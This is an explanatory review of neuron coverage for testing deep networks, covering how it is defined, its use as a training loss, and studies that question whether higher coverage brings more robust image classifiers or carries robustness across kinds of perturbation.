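Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of branches, such as the two outcomes of an "if", that the tests reach. Tests will miss a bug in a line they never run, though high coverage doesn't prove a program correct. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for the two most critical levels of software.

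In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. They describe a program that fails only when its input is one particular number, which random tests would almost never hit. They compare it to a network that sorts images into faces and cars and has neurons for "nose" and "red". If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary testing will probably miss the mistake, because few pictures show faces with red noses.

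Code coverage is not useful for testing a neural network, because the network runs the same multiplications for every image and its behaviour depends on the learned weights. Pei and colleagues fed ten random inputs to each of 15 networks. The inputs ran 100% of the Python code every time, but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in the three ImageNet networks.

The analogy depends on different neurons doing different jobs, as different lines of code do. Pei and colleagues checked this by comparing the neurons that pairs of digit images activated in a network of 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of two different digits shared 46, so neurons do specialise, but with a lot of overlap.

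*NCCR* (2025) reports a similar pattern and argues against coverage because blindly trying to activate more neurons is unreasonable if each class activates its own fairly fixed set. This objection is strongest for single images. Covering all neurons across a whole dataset only requires that each neuron be activated by at least one image, so the classes can keep their separate sets.

### The definition

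Layers can produce outputs on very different scales, so the usual calculation first rescales them. For input $x$, the neuron with the lowest output $o$ in each layer gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1:

$$\tilde o(n,x)=\frac{o(n,x)-\min_{m}o(m,x)}{\max_{m}o(m,x)-\min_{m}o(m,x)},$$

where $m$ runs over the neurons in the same layer as $n$. For a set of inputs $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

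$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \tilde o(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for at least one", but the text counts a neuron as soon as a single input activates it.)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the definition with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. One input gives a coverage of 4/6 at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 at a threshold of 0.75. Hidden outputs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 would produce these figures, because they rescale to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, of which four exceed 0 and one exceeds 0.75. The output neuron is alone in its layer, so there is nothing to rescale it against, and it counts as inactive in this example.

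A second input produces hidden outputs of 4, 0, 1, 0 and 2, which rescale to 1, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. It activates the first hidden neuron, which the first input did not. With both inputs, coverage rises to 5/6 at a threshold of 0 and to 2/6 at a threshold of 0.75. Adding inputs can raise coverage but never lower it.

Coverage therefore depends heavily on both the threshold and the rescaling. Rescaling gives the most active neuron in a layer a score of 1 on every input, even if its output is tiny, so coverage measures how active a neuron is compared with the others in its layer.

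Pei and colleagues used coverage to search for test images. Their program starts with an image that several networks trained for the same task all label alike. It then follows the gradient to change the image, to try to make one network label it differently from the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The search does not change the networks.

### Finer measures

With a single threshold, outputs of 0.76 and 1 count the same. Ma and colleagues proposed measures based on each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training images. For $k$-multisection coverage, they split the interval between these two outputs into $k$ equal sections and calculate the share of sections, over all neurons, that the test images reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts how many of the regions below each neuron's minimum and above its maximum the test images reach.

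Suppose a neuron's outputs range from 0 to 10 in training, that range is divided into $k = 5$ equal sections, and four test images produce 1, 1.5, 7 and 12. The first two fall in the same section and the third in another, so multisection coverage is 2/5. The fourth exceeds the training maximum and none falls below the minimum, so boundary coverage is 1/2.

With $k=1{,}000$ sections per neuron, 5,000 ImageNet test images reached 43.0% of the sections in a ResNet-50 but 4.1% of the outer regions (boundary coverage). Adding 5,000 adversarial images from the basic iterative method raised boundary coverage to 11.5%, while adding 5,000 from the Carlini–Wagner attack instead raised it to 4.7%. Both attacks are designed to fool the network, so boundary coverage seems to depend more on how strongly an attack disturbs the neurons than on whether it succeeds.

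Other criteria consider neurons together. Top-$k$ coverage, also from Ma and colleagues, counts the neurons that have ever been among the $k$ most active in their layer. According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), one criterion borrowed from software testing requires each neuron to have an independent effect on each neuron in the next layer. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes criteria that follow paths through several layers, and also TensorFuzz, which groups similar sets of neuron outputs into clusters and counts the clusters.

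*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) measures an image's surprise by how far its activation trace, the vector of its neuron outputs, lies from the traces of training images. One version uses two distances. Let $d_a$ be the distance from the new image's trace to the nearest training trace of the class that the network predicts, and let $d_b$ be the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. The surprise is $d_a/d_b$. Another version uses the negative logarithm of the trace's estimated probability density, so an image whose trace lies in a sparsely populated region has higher surprise.

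Surprise coverage divides the range from 0 to a chosen maximum surprise into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one test image. With a maximum of 2 and four buckets, images with surprises of 0.3, 0.45, 0.9 and 1.7 fill three buckets, so coverage is 75%. Surprise has no upper limit, so the maximum is needed to exclude irrelevant images. A traffic sign, for example, would have a very high surprise for an animal classifier but would be a poor test. Kim and colleagues want a test set that ranges from familiar to very unfamiliar images, which a count of active neurons can't guarantee.

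### Coverage as a training loss

In *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to raise coverage during training. Their goal was domain generalisation, the ability to cope with domains absent from training, as in the PACS test.

Inactive neurons are a reasonable concern because, as with dead capsules, training on an image doesn't correct a neuron's outgoing weights if the neuron's output is zero. If no training image activates the neuron, an unfamiliar image that does will bring uncorrected weights into the calculation.

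Coverage can't serve as a loss directly. It is a count, and a count doesn't change when an output rises from 0.001 to 0.004, so it provides no gradient. Tian and colleagues replaced it with the outputs themselves:

1. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), mark every neuron as inactive.
2. For each batch of images, rescale the outputs within each layer. Mark any neuron whose output exceeds $t$ as active for the rest of the epoch.
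3. Add up the outputs of the neurons that are still inactive, and adjust the weights to raise this sum while lowering the classification loss.

With $I$ for the set of inactive neurons and $L_c$ for the classification loss, the loss on a dataset $D$ is

$$L_{\text{cov}}(D)=L_c(D)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\sum_{n\in I}\tilde o(n,x).$$

The usual settings were $\lambda=0.1$ and $t=0.005$. If three inactive neurons have outputs of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, the coverage term lowers the loss by only 0.0007, but its gradient pushes all three outputs up until they pass the threshold. This threshold is very low. A neuron counts as active once its rescaled output exceeds 0.5% of the layer's range, whereas Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage.

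The coverage term has two weaknesses. A neuron whose output after a ReLU is exactly zero has no gradient, so the term can strengthen a weak output but can't activate that neuron. Training can also satisfy the term by raising a neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, which activates the neuron without making it detect anything useful. In software terms, the method rewrites the program so that the existing tests reach more of it, rather than adding tests.

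### The gradient term

The second part of the method compares each training image with an augmented copy. Tian and colleagues liken neuron activation to a program's control flow, meaning which parts run, and gradients to its data flow, meaning how values pass between them. Their similarity term is the distance between the gradients that the original images $D$ and the augmented images $\hat D$ produce for the network's weights $\theta$:

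$$L_{\text{sim}}=\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cov}}(D)-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cov}}(\hat D)\big\|_2 .$$

Comparing gradients differs from AugMix's penalty on inconsistent predictions, as a small linear model shows. Suppose the model has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The original example is (1, 0) and the altered copy is (0, 1). The model predicts 0.5 for both, so a penalty on differing predictions would be zero. But the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the error times the input, so the gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). These are 0.71 apart because the model relies on a different input for each example. If both predictions were exactly right, both gradients would be zero, and so would the difference between them.

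The full objective is

$$L_{\text{cov}}(D)+L_{\text{cov}}(\hat D)+\beta L_{\text{sim}},$$

with $\beta=0.01$. Minimising $L_{\text{sim}}$ means taking the gradient of a gradient, so training needs an additional backward pass. Classifying an image afterwards costs no more than usual.

### Separating coverage from augmentation

Every version of the method uses augmented images, so the fair baseline is a network trained on the same images with the ordinary loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For CIFAR-10-C, the augmentation is AugMix and the test uses only the highest severity, 5. For digits, the networks train on 10,000 MNIST images and copies with inverted brightness, and the score is the average over four other digit collections. For PACS, the augmentation is crops, flips and colour changes; each network trains on one domain, and the score is the average over the other three.

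| Test | No added augmentation | Augmentation only | With coverage term | With gradient term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.2 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Digits | 49.3 | 69.4 | – | – | 73.4 |
| PACS, trained on photographs | – | 42.5 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| PACS, trained on art | – | 69.9 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| PACS, trained on cartoons | – | 74.5 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
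| PACS, trained on sketches | – | 42.8 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 53.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix accounts for 20.4 of the 23 points of accuracy gained. The coverage term adds 1.2 points by itself, or 1.6 when the gradient term is already in use. Two thirds of the two terms' combined gain over AugMix comes from the four kinds of noise and from contrast. Accuracy under Gaussian noise, for example, rose from 58.0% to 66.2%, but accuracy barely changed for four of the five kinds of blur.

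Augmentation also accounts for most of the gain on digits, 20.1 of the 24.1 points. MNIST digits are always white on black, so adding inverted copies helps a network read dark house numbers on light walls. The coverage and gradient terms together add the remaining four points, but Tian and colleagues didn't test them separately on digits. With the same inverted images, the best competing method reached 72.0%, 1.4 points below the new method.

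The best evidence for the method comes from the PACS dataset. Averaged over the four training domains, adding the coverage term to augmentation raises the score by 2.4 points, adding the gradient term raises it by 3.5, and adding both raises it by 6.4. The coverage term therefore helps here, but less than the gradient term.

The ten-point gain for sketches is harder to explain. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on paintings, 11.6 on cartoons and 5.9 on photographs. On cartoons, augmentation alone scored 54.2%. Adding only the coverage term lowered this to 51.9%, and adding only the gradient term lowered it to 53.4%, but adding both raised it to 65.8%. The terms may reinforce each other, or much of the gain may be due to chance, which the tables can't rule out because they don't show how much accuracy varied between runs.

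Another comparison suggests that the cartoon result doesn't depend on high coverage. Tian and colleagues replaced the coverage loss with an L1 penalty on the same layers. An L1 penalty is a standard way to make a network select a few features, which is roughly the opposite of activating every neuron, but the network still scored 64.0% on cartoons. The penalty brought no real benefit on photographs and paintings, and the average over the three domains was 46.1%, seven points below the full method.

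When networks were trained on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth, the paper reports that its method averaged 86.2% accuracy with a ResNet-18, against 85.2% for the best competitor. However, the four individual scores average 85.5%, which cuts the lead to about 0.3 points. The method also led by 0.5 points on the Office-Home dataset and 0.7 points on VLCS.

In a test on street scenes, the gains also shrank as the starting network improved. Networks trained on computer-game images labeled each region of real photographs and were scored on the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. The method raised the score from 29.7% to 34.7% for a basic network, from 33.9% to 35.6% for a stronger one and from 36.6% to 37.2% for the strongest.

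The largest gap in the evidence is that the results tables don't report coverage. They show that adding the loss improved accuracy, but not how many more neurons became active or whether the networks whose coverage rose most also gained the most accuracy. Tian and colleagues examine two neurons in networks trained on sketches. One never became active under ordinary training. With the new loss, it responded to eyes in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the network correctly classified pictures of people that the ordinarily trained network had misclassified. This is what the theory predicts, but two chosen neurons can't show that the theory holds for the whole network.

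### After 2021

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the same three benchmarks (digits, CIFAR-10-C and PACS), but Tian and colleagues' method isn't among the 14 methods it lists for comparison.

Three members of the original team moved away from coverage as a loss. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, object that dividing neurons into active and inactive discards most of the information about how they behave. They combine each neuron's output with its influence on the prediction and estimate how densely the training images populate each possible value $z$ of the result. With $\kappa(z)$ for that density and $r$ for the density that counts as full coverage, the coverage of a value is

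$$\Phi(z)=\frac{\min(\kappa(z),r)}{r}.$$

Each value a neuron can take scores 1 if training images often produce it and 0 if they never do. A network's score is the average over all values and neurons.

Liu and colleagues used this score to choose which version of a network to keep from a training run. Across four domain-generalisation datasets, the chosen versions were 0.2 to 1.1 points more accurate on unfamiliar domains than versions chosen by accuracy on familiar images, depending on the architecture. The best possible choice, made using the test images, would have gained 2.3 to 3.1 points. The same measure can flag unfamiliar inputs, since they tend to produce values that were rare in training.

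Other researchers raise coverage by changing the data. Engineers can retrain a network on images from a coverage-guided search, although *FuzzInsight* (2026) finds that the choice of coverage criterion then makes little difference to robustness. For language models, *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage of features instead of neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Coverage is then the number of task-relevant features that the training data activates, divided by the number that a large reference collection activates.

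To fill the gaps, Li and colleagues ask a language model to write examples of each missing feature and keep only those that activate it strongly. With 2,000 such examples, a model followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar procedure for safety training data that reached 99.74% of its target features, and *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses feature coverage to select training images. Unlike Tian and colleagues' loss, these methods can't raise coverage by shifting a bias, because they need an actual input that activates each feature. But Li and colleagues tested instruction following, toxicity detection, reward modelling and behaviour steering, so their results provide little evidence about robustness to small input changes.

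## Does higher neuron coverage mean a more robust network?

If neuron coverage is a useful measure, test images with higher coverage should expose more mistakes, and retraining on them should make a network more robust. Most researchers who tested these predictions found weak or inconsistent links between coverage and these outcomes. Retraining on images from a coverage-guided search can help, but the improvement seems to come from the altered images rather than the coverage.

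### Do high-coverage tests find more mistakes?

Harel-Canada and colleagues built sets of test images that differed in coverage and counted the mistakes each set exposed. Each set began as 100 ordinary images, which they altered with PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack. To raise coverage, they added a penalty to the attack:

$$\lambda\sum_l D\big(o_l(x+\delta),U\big).$$

Here $o_l$ stands for the outputs of layer $l$, $U$ is a uniform distribution and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. The penalty is large when a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity, so it pushes the attack to activate the others too.

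They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks by varying the penalty strength, attack settings and target layers. They then correlated coverage with the attack's success rate for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and activation threshold. Two correlations were strongly positive and 33 were negative, so they concluded that raising coverage probably makes mistakes harder to find.

However, the count of two positive results includes only strong correlations, of at least 0.7, while the count of 33 negative results includes correlations of any size. Overall, there were 23 positive and 33 negative correlations, of which two positive and one negative were strong. Coverage was therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes, but it was not consistently harmful.

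They also checked whether the images still looked natural and whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes. Coverage had a strong positive link with naturalness in one of 64 results and a negative link in 44. It had a strong positive link with evenness in three results and a negative link in 21. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage tends to push images towards those classes.

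As the penalty grew from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. But optimizing an attack for two objectives often makes it worse at each, so a different penalty might have had a similar effect.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, suggest why coverage is a poor guide. Coverage criteria can divide a network's possible behaviour into a vast number of regions. Even if 100 neurons could only be on or off, they would have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Natural images are sparse in this space, while adversarial examples occur throughout it. A search designed to cause mistakes can therefore find them almost anywhere, and Li and colleagues think that this, not high coverage, explains the earlier successes of coverage-guided testing. They also found no correlation between a natural test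 set's coverage and its number of misclassified images, according to Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*

An experiment in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) fits this explanation. The researchers limited how much a gradient-based attack could change coverage, and the attack still fooled their networks almost every time.

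A better criterion might work where simple neuron coverage fails. One proposal, NLC, measures how a whole layer's outputs are distributed instead of counting active neurons. But *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) objects that NLC has no known upper limit, and questions how the original study ranked its test sets. *FuzzInsight* notes that NLC's value can also change with the order of the images.

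### Are networks with higher coverage more robust?

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared networks on the same test images. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image can move in any direction before the network's answer might change.

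Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to have lower CLEVER robustness scores, with rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. At a correlation of −0.2, the network with higher coverage has the lower score in about 60% of random pairs. The relationship is weak and depends on the coverage criterion. On CIFAR-10, a measure that counts only outputs above the training maximum had a weak positive correlation with the score.

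Dong and colleagues also measured how much adding the adversarial examples to the test set raised coverage. Larger increases in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness after retraining. The only significant correlations were negative, for top-$k$ coverage on CIFAR-10.

The analogy between neural networks and software may not hold for repairs. A programmer fixes a bug by changing only the faulty lines, but retraining a network can change every weight. Retraining may therefore fail to remove the weakness that a test exposed, and it may create new ones.

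The comparison included several families of networks, and one family often showed the opposite correlations. Architecture can affect both coverage and robustness, so we can't tell from these correlations how raising a particular network's coverage would affect its robustness.

### Fuzzing and retraining

In software testing, fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. The version for image classifiers typically works like this:

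1. Start with a queue of images that the network classifies correctly, called seeds.
2. Take an image from the queue and alter it, for example by changing its brightness or adding blur, while keeping its label.
3. If the network now gets the image wrong, save it as a failure.
4. If the network is still right but the image raises coverage, put it in the queue for further alteration. Otherwise, discard it.
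5. After many rounds, retrain the network on the failures with their correct labels.

Coverage matters only in step 4. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the search with one that ignores coverage.

Yan and colleagues compared coverage-guided retraining with adversarial training, which generates new worst-case examples throughout training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their eight networks. In related attack experiments, they used perturbations of $L_\infty$ size 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.031 on the other two datasets.

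| Network | Retraining method | Clean images | Coverage-guided images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Coverage-guided | 98.7 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Adversarial | 97.0 | 90.1 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 75.4 | 60.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.7 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| Third SVHN network | Coverage-guided | 94.3 | 84.5 | 1.1 |
| Third SVHN network | Adversarial | 87.7 | 74.1 | 50.6 |

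Coverage-guided retraining gave almost no protection against PGD. It also helped only slightly on images like those used in the retraining, where the three networks had already scored 89.9%, 59.1% and 79.4% beforehand. But the two methods differed in more than coverage. The coverage-guided search used alterations such as rotation and blur, and retraining used a fixed set of images instead of new ones at each step. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice of training alterations than about coverage.

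In another experiment, they enlarged the training set in ten steps, each time adding 250 images chosen to raise coverage, and retrained the network on each version. Coverage grew, but none of their 11 measures of robustness improved steadily.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated this work with an additional dataset and a larger network. They also added a comparison missing from the original work, dividing the failures into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retraining networks on each group. None of the 11 robustness measures differed significantly between the two groups, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small advantage for coverage.

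Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar comparison with YOLOv3, a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They altered images with either natural changes or an adversarial attack that makes the detector report many people who aren't there. An altered image counted as a failure if the detector's score fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. Some searches also required the altered image to have higher coverage.

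The table shows the average improvement after retraining, as a percentage of the original network's score.

| Failures used for retraining | Test images | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Natural changes | Corrupted | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9 | 36.4 |
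| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Ignoring coverage gave a slightly better result in five of the six rows, but the differences are too small to be meaningful. Each figure in the last column is the average of only two networks, and for natural changes tested on adversarial images, those two improved by 58.3% and 68.6%. The coverage requirement can also leave fewer images for retraining. Part of the improvement in both columns may come from new photographs, because the failures came from 5,000 images the original network hadn't trained on.

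*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents SENSEI, a method that borrows from fuzzing but doesn't need coverage. SENSEI uses a genetic search, which repeatedly changes and selects candidates, to find the most useful altered version of a training image. It saves time by skipping many images. In the published code, the standard setting guides the search by the network's loss, which makes SENSEI closer to adversarial training than to coverage-guided testing, though it doesn't search for a worst-case change to every pixel.

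*Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study from 2020, provides some evidence that such a search is worth the effort. Augmentation with a genetic algorithm made an image classifier more robust than two random methods did. Developers interviewed for the study wanted augmentation that wouldn't slow down training.

### What does a gain of 77.53 points mean?

*FuzzInsight* reports a much larger gain from coverage-guided retraining. Its experiments combine seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds on four datasets. The researchers retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with others. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

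| Dataset | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66 | 89.44 | 86.78 |
| SVHN | 7.12 | 68.63 | 61.51 |
| Traffic signs | 1.13 | 77.94 | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39 | 85.44 | 85.05 |
| Average | 2.82 | 80.36 | 77.53 |

The accuracy before retraining is close to zero because the search kept only images that the original network got wrong. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 foggy images correctly and is then tested only on the 100 it got wrong. It scores 0%. A second network that also gets 900 of the 1,000 right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first network's, would score about 90% on those 100 images. The test would show a gain of 90 points even though the two networks are equally robust to fog.

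Real networks share many mistakes, so selection may not explain the whole gain, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest that it matters a great deal. Not all of their coverage-guided test images were failures, and retraining raised accuracy on the test images by only 1 to 7 points on seven of their eight networks. (Training failed on the eighth.) They also retrained on far fewer images, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

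In *FuzzInsight*, a network could also be trained on one altered copy of a photograph and tested on another, because all the searches started from the ordinary test images. On CIFAR-100, the searches produced 923,289 failures from 7,400 seed photographs, or about 125 per photograph. After retraining, the network scored 85.44% on altered images, compared with the original network's 74.0% on clean ones. The choice of seeds partly explains the higher score, since the searches started only from photographs that the original network had classified correctly.

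The same overlap affects the claim that retraining hardly changed clean accuracy, since the researchers measured that accuracy on the photographs they had used as seeds. Testing on altered copies of new photographs, whether or not the original network gets those copies wrong, would give a fairer estimate of robustness. Running the search again on the retrained network would also show how easily it still fails.

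The coverage criterion made little difference to the gain, but the slowest criterion took about 25 times as long as the fastest. The choice of seeds mattered much more. One method used only 7% of the available photographs on average, and retraining on the failures it found lowered clean accuracy by 21 points. On CIFAR-100, its gain was 60 points smaller than the gain from the method that spread the search most evenly. A greater variety of photographs probably helped, but networks trained on more of the seeds may also have seen more of the test photographs.

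All 84 combinations used a coverage criterion, so the experiments can't show whether coverage contributed anything. The similar results for all seven criteria, together with the comparisons by Yang et al. and Pavlitskaya et al., suggest that a search without coverage might have done about as well.

### Do these results count against coverage as a training loss?

Most of these experiments raise coverage by changing the images, whereas Tian and colleagues' coverage loss changes the network. A weak link between a test set's coverage and the mistakes it exposes therefore doesn't show that the loss is useless.

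Two results are closer to their method. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different networks and found that those with higher coverage were slightly less robust. Most of the detectors that Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained had lower coverage than the original, even though they were more robust. However, neither group trained a network to raise its coverage. Dong and colleagues also measured a different kind of robustness, to adversarial perturbations, whereas the coverage loss had its best results on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches and cartoons.

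A more direct problem is that few neurons may be inactive. Yan and colleagues found that the ordinary training images already covered every neuron in a small MNIST network at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. Tian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.005, which is even easier to reach. Their method marks all neurons as inactive again at the start of each pass through the data, so in such a network the loss would mostly strengthen neurons that would become active later in the pass anyway. Larger networks may differ, and Tian and colleagues did find a neuron that stayed inactive throughout ordinary training.

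The accuracy gains from the coverage loss could therefore be real even if the explanation for them is wrong. One could check this by training the same network with a loss that strengthens randomly chosen neurons, whether or not they are inactive. If accuracy rose by the same amount, higher coverage would not be the reason for the gains.

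## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another, so a network with high neuron coverage could do well on sketches and badly under adversarial attack. Training against one kind of change sometimes makes a network worse at handling another. Varied augmentation and varied training images help with a wider range of changes, but unevenly.

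### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training against small pixel changes also protects against rotations and shifts. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shift it by about 10% of its width, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each such change has only three parameters, so they could try 775 combinations of values on each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination.

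| Dataset | Training | Clean | Random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Random rotations and shifts | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
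| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten random changes | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |

Adversarial training barely changed accuracy under rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, but clearly reduced it on MNIST. The reduction came from the shifts. Under the worst shift alone, accuracy fell from 89.8% with ordinary training to 34.1% with adversarial training, while accuracy under the worst rotation alone hardly changed. When Engstrom and colleagues combined a pixel attack with a rotation and shift, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

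Gradient attacks, which work well on pixels, are poor at finding harmful rotations. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, but picking the worst of ten random changes cut it to 20.1%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and position vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on them.

### Defending against several attacks at once

Even if each kind of training protects against its own attack, training against all of them may not make a model robust to them all at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed that such combined robustness can be impossible even in principle. They used the toy problem from the debate about clean accuracy, which has one strong feature that usually equals the class label (+1 or −1) and 10,000 weak features that each average 0.05 times the label.

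As before, an $L_\infty$ attacker with a limit of 0.1 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An $L_1$ attacker has a limit on the total size of all the changes. With a limit of 2, this attacker can flip the strong feature but can barely change the sum of the weak ones. After the $L_\infty$ attack, inputs of class +1 usually have a strong feature of +1, and their weak features average −0.05. Inputs of class −1 have the same distribution after the $L_1$ attack. No classifier can tell the two groups apart, so every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks.

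Rotations cause a similar conflict, because an attacker can move the strong pixel to a place where the classifier expects a weak one.

Real images may not behave like this, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on two attacks at once, using whichever was more effective on each image. In the table, the limit is the accuracy a network could reach if defending against one attack didn't weaken its defense against the other, based on networks trained against each attack separately. The last column shows results against an attacker who combines weaker versions of both changes in the same image. All figures are percentages.

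| Dataset and attacks | Limit | Worse of the two attacks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.3 or rotation and shift | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 4/255 or rotation and shift | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 4/255 or $L_1$ 2000/255 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Joint training fell five to eight points short of the limit but did far better than relying on robustness to one kind of change to carry over to another. The CIFAR-10 network trained only against $L_\infty$ attacks scored 8.7% when the attacker could also choose rotations and shifts. Mixing pixel changes with rotations was much more harmful than mixing two kinds of pixel change.

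Training jointly on three pixel attacks ($L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$) failed on MNIST, where accuracy was only about 50%. The network had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold, which works against an $L_\infty$ attack because it can't brighten a black pixel enough to cross the threshold. $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks can, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so gradient searches don't find the change. Training on the results of those searches therefore taught the network to mask its gradient.

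*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that these accuracies could fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper describes 20 to 40 restarts. The gap between joint and specialised training persisted in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), where the best joint method matched specialised networks in only one setting, an $L_\infty$ attack combined with rotation and shift.

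### Random rotations and pixel attacks

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) studied random rotations rather than worst-case ones, because most rotations in practice are accidental. Training networks on wider ranges of rotation made their predictions steadier under rotation but easier to change with a pixel attack. Using group-equivariant networks, which build rotation into the architecture, didn't remove this conflict. Adversarial training with larger perturbations had the opposite effect, making predictions less steady under rotations and shifts.

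The table shows accuracy in per cent for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD at $L_\infty$ 8/255, and the rotations are by random angles of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Clean | Rotated | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
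| Both together | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Both, with gradually rising difficulty | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |

Adversarial training alone hardly changed accuracy on rotated images at this range. Performance dropped when one network had to learn robustness to both adversarial changes and rotations. Much of that drop was a general loss of accuracy, since even clean accuracy fell to 54.6%. Training on the two in sequence didn't help because the network lost its earlier robustness.

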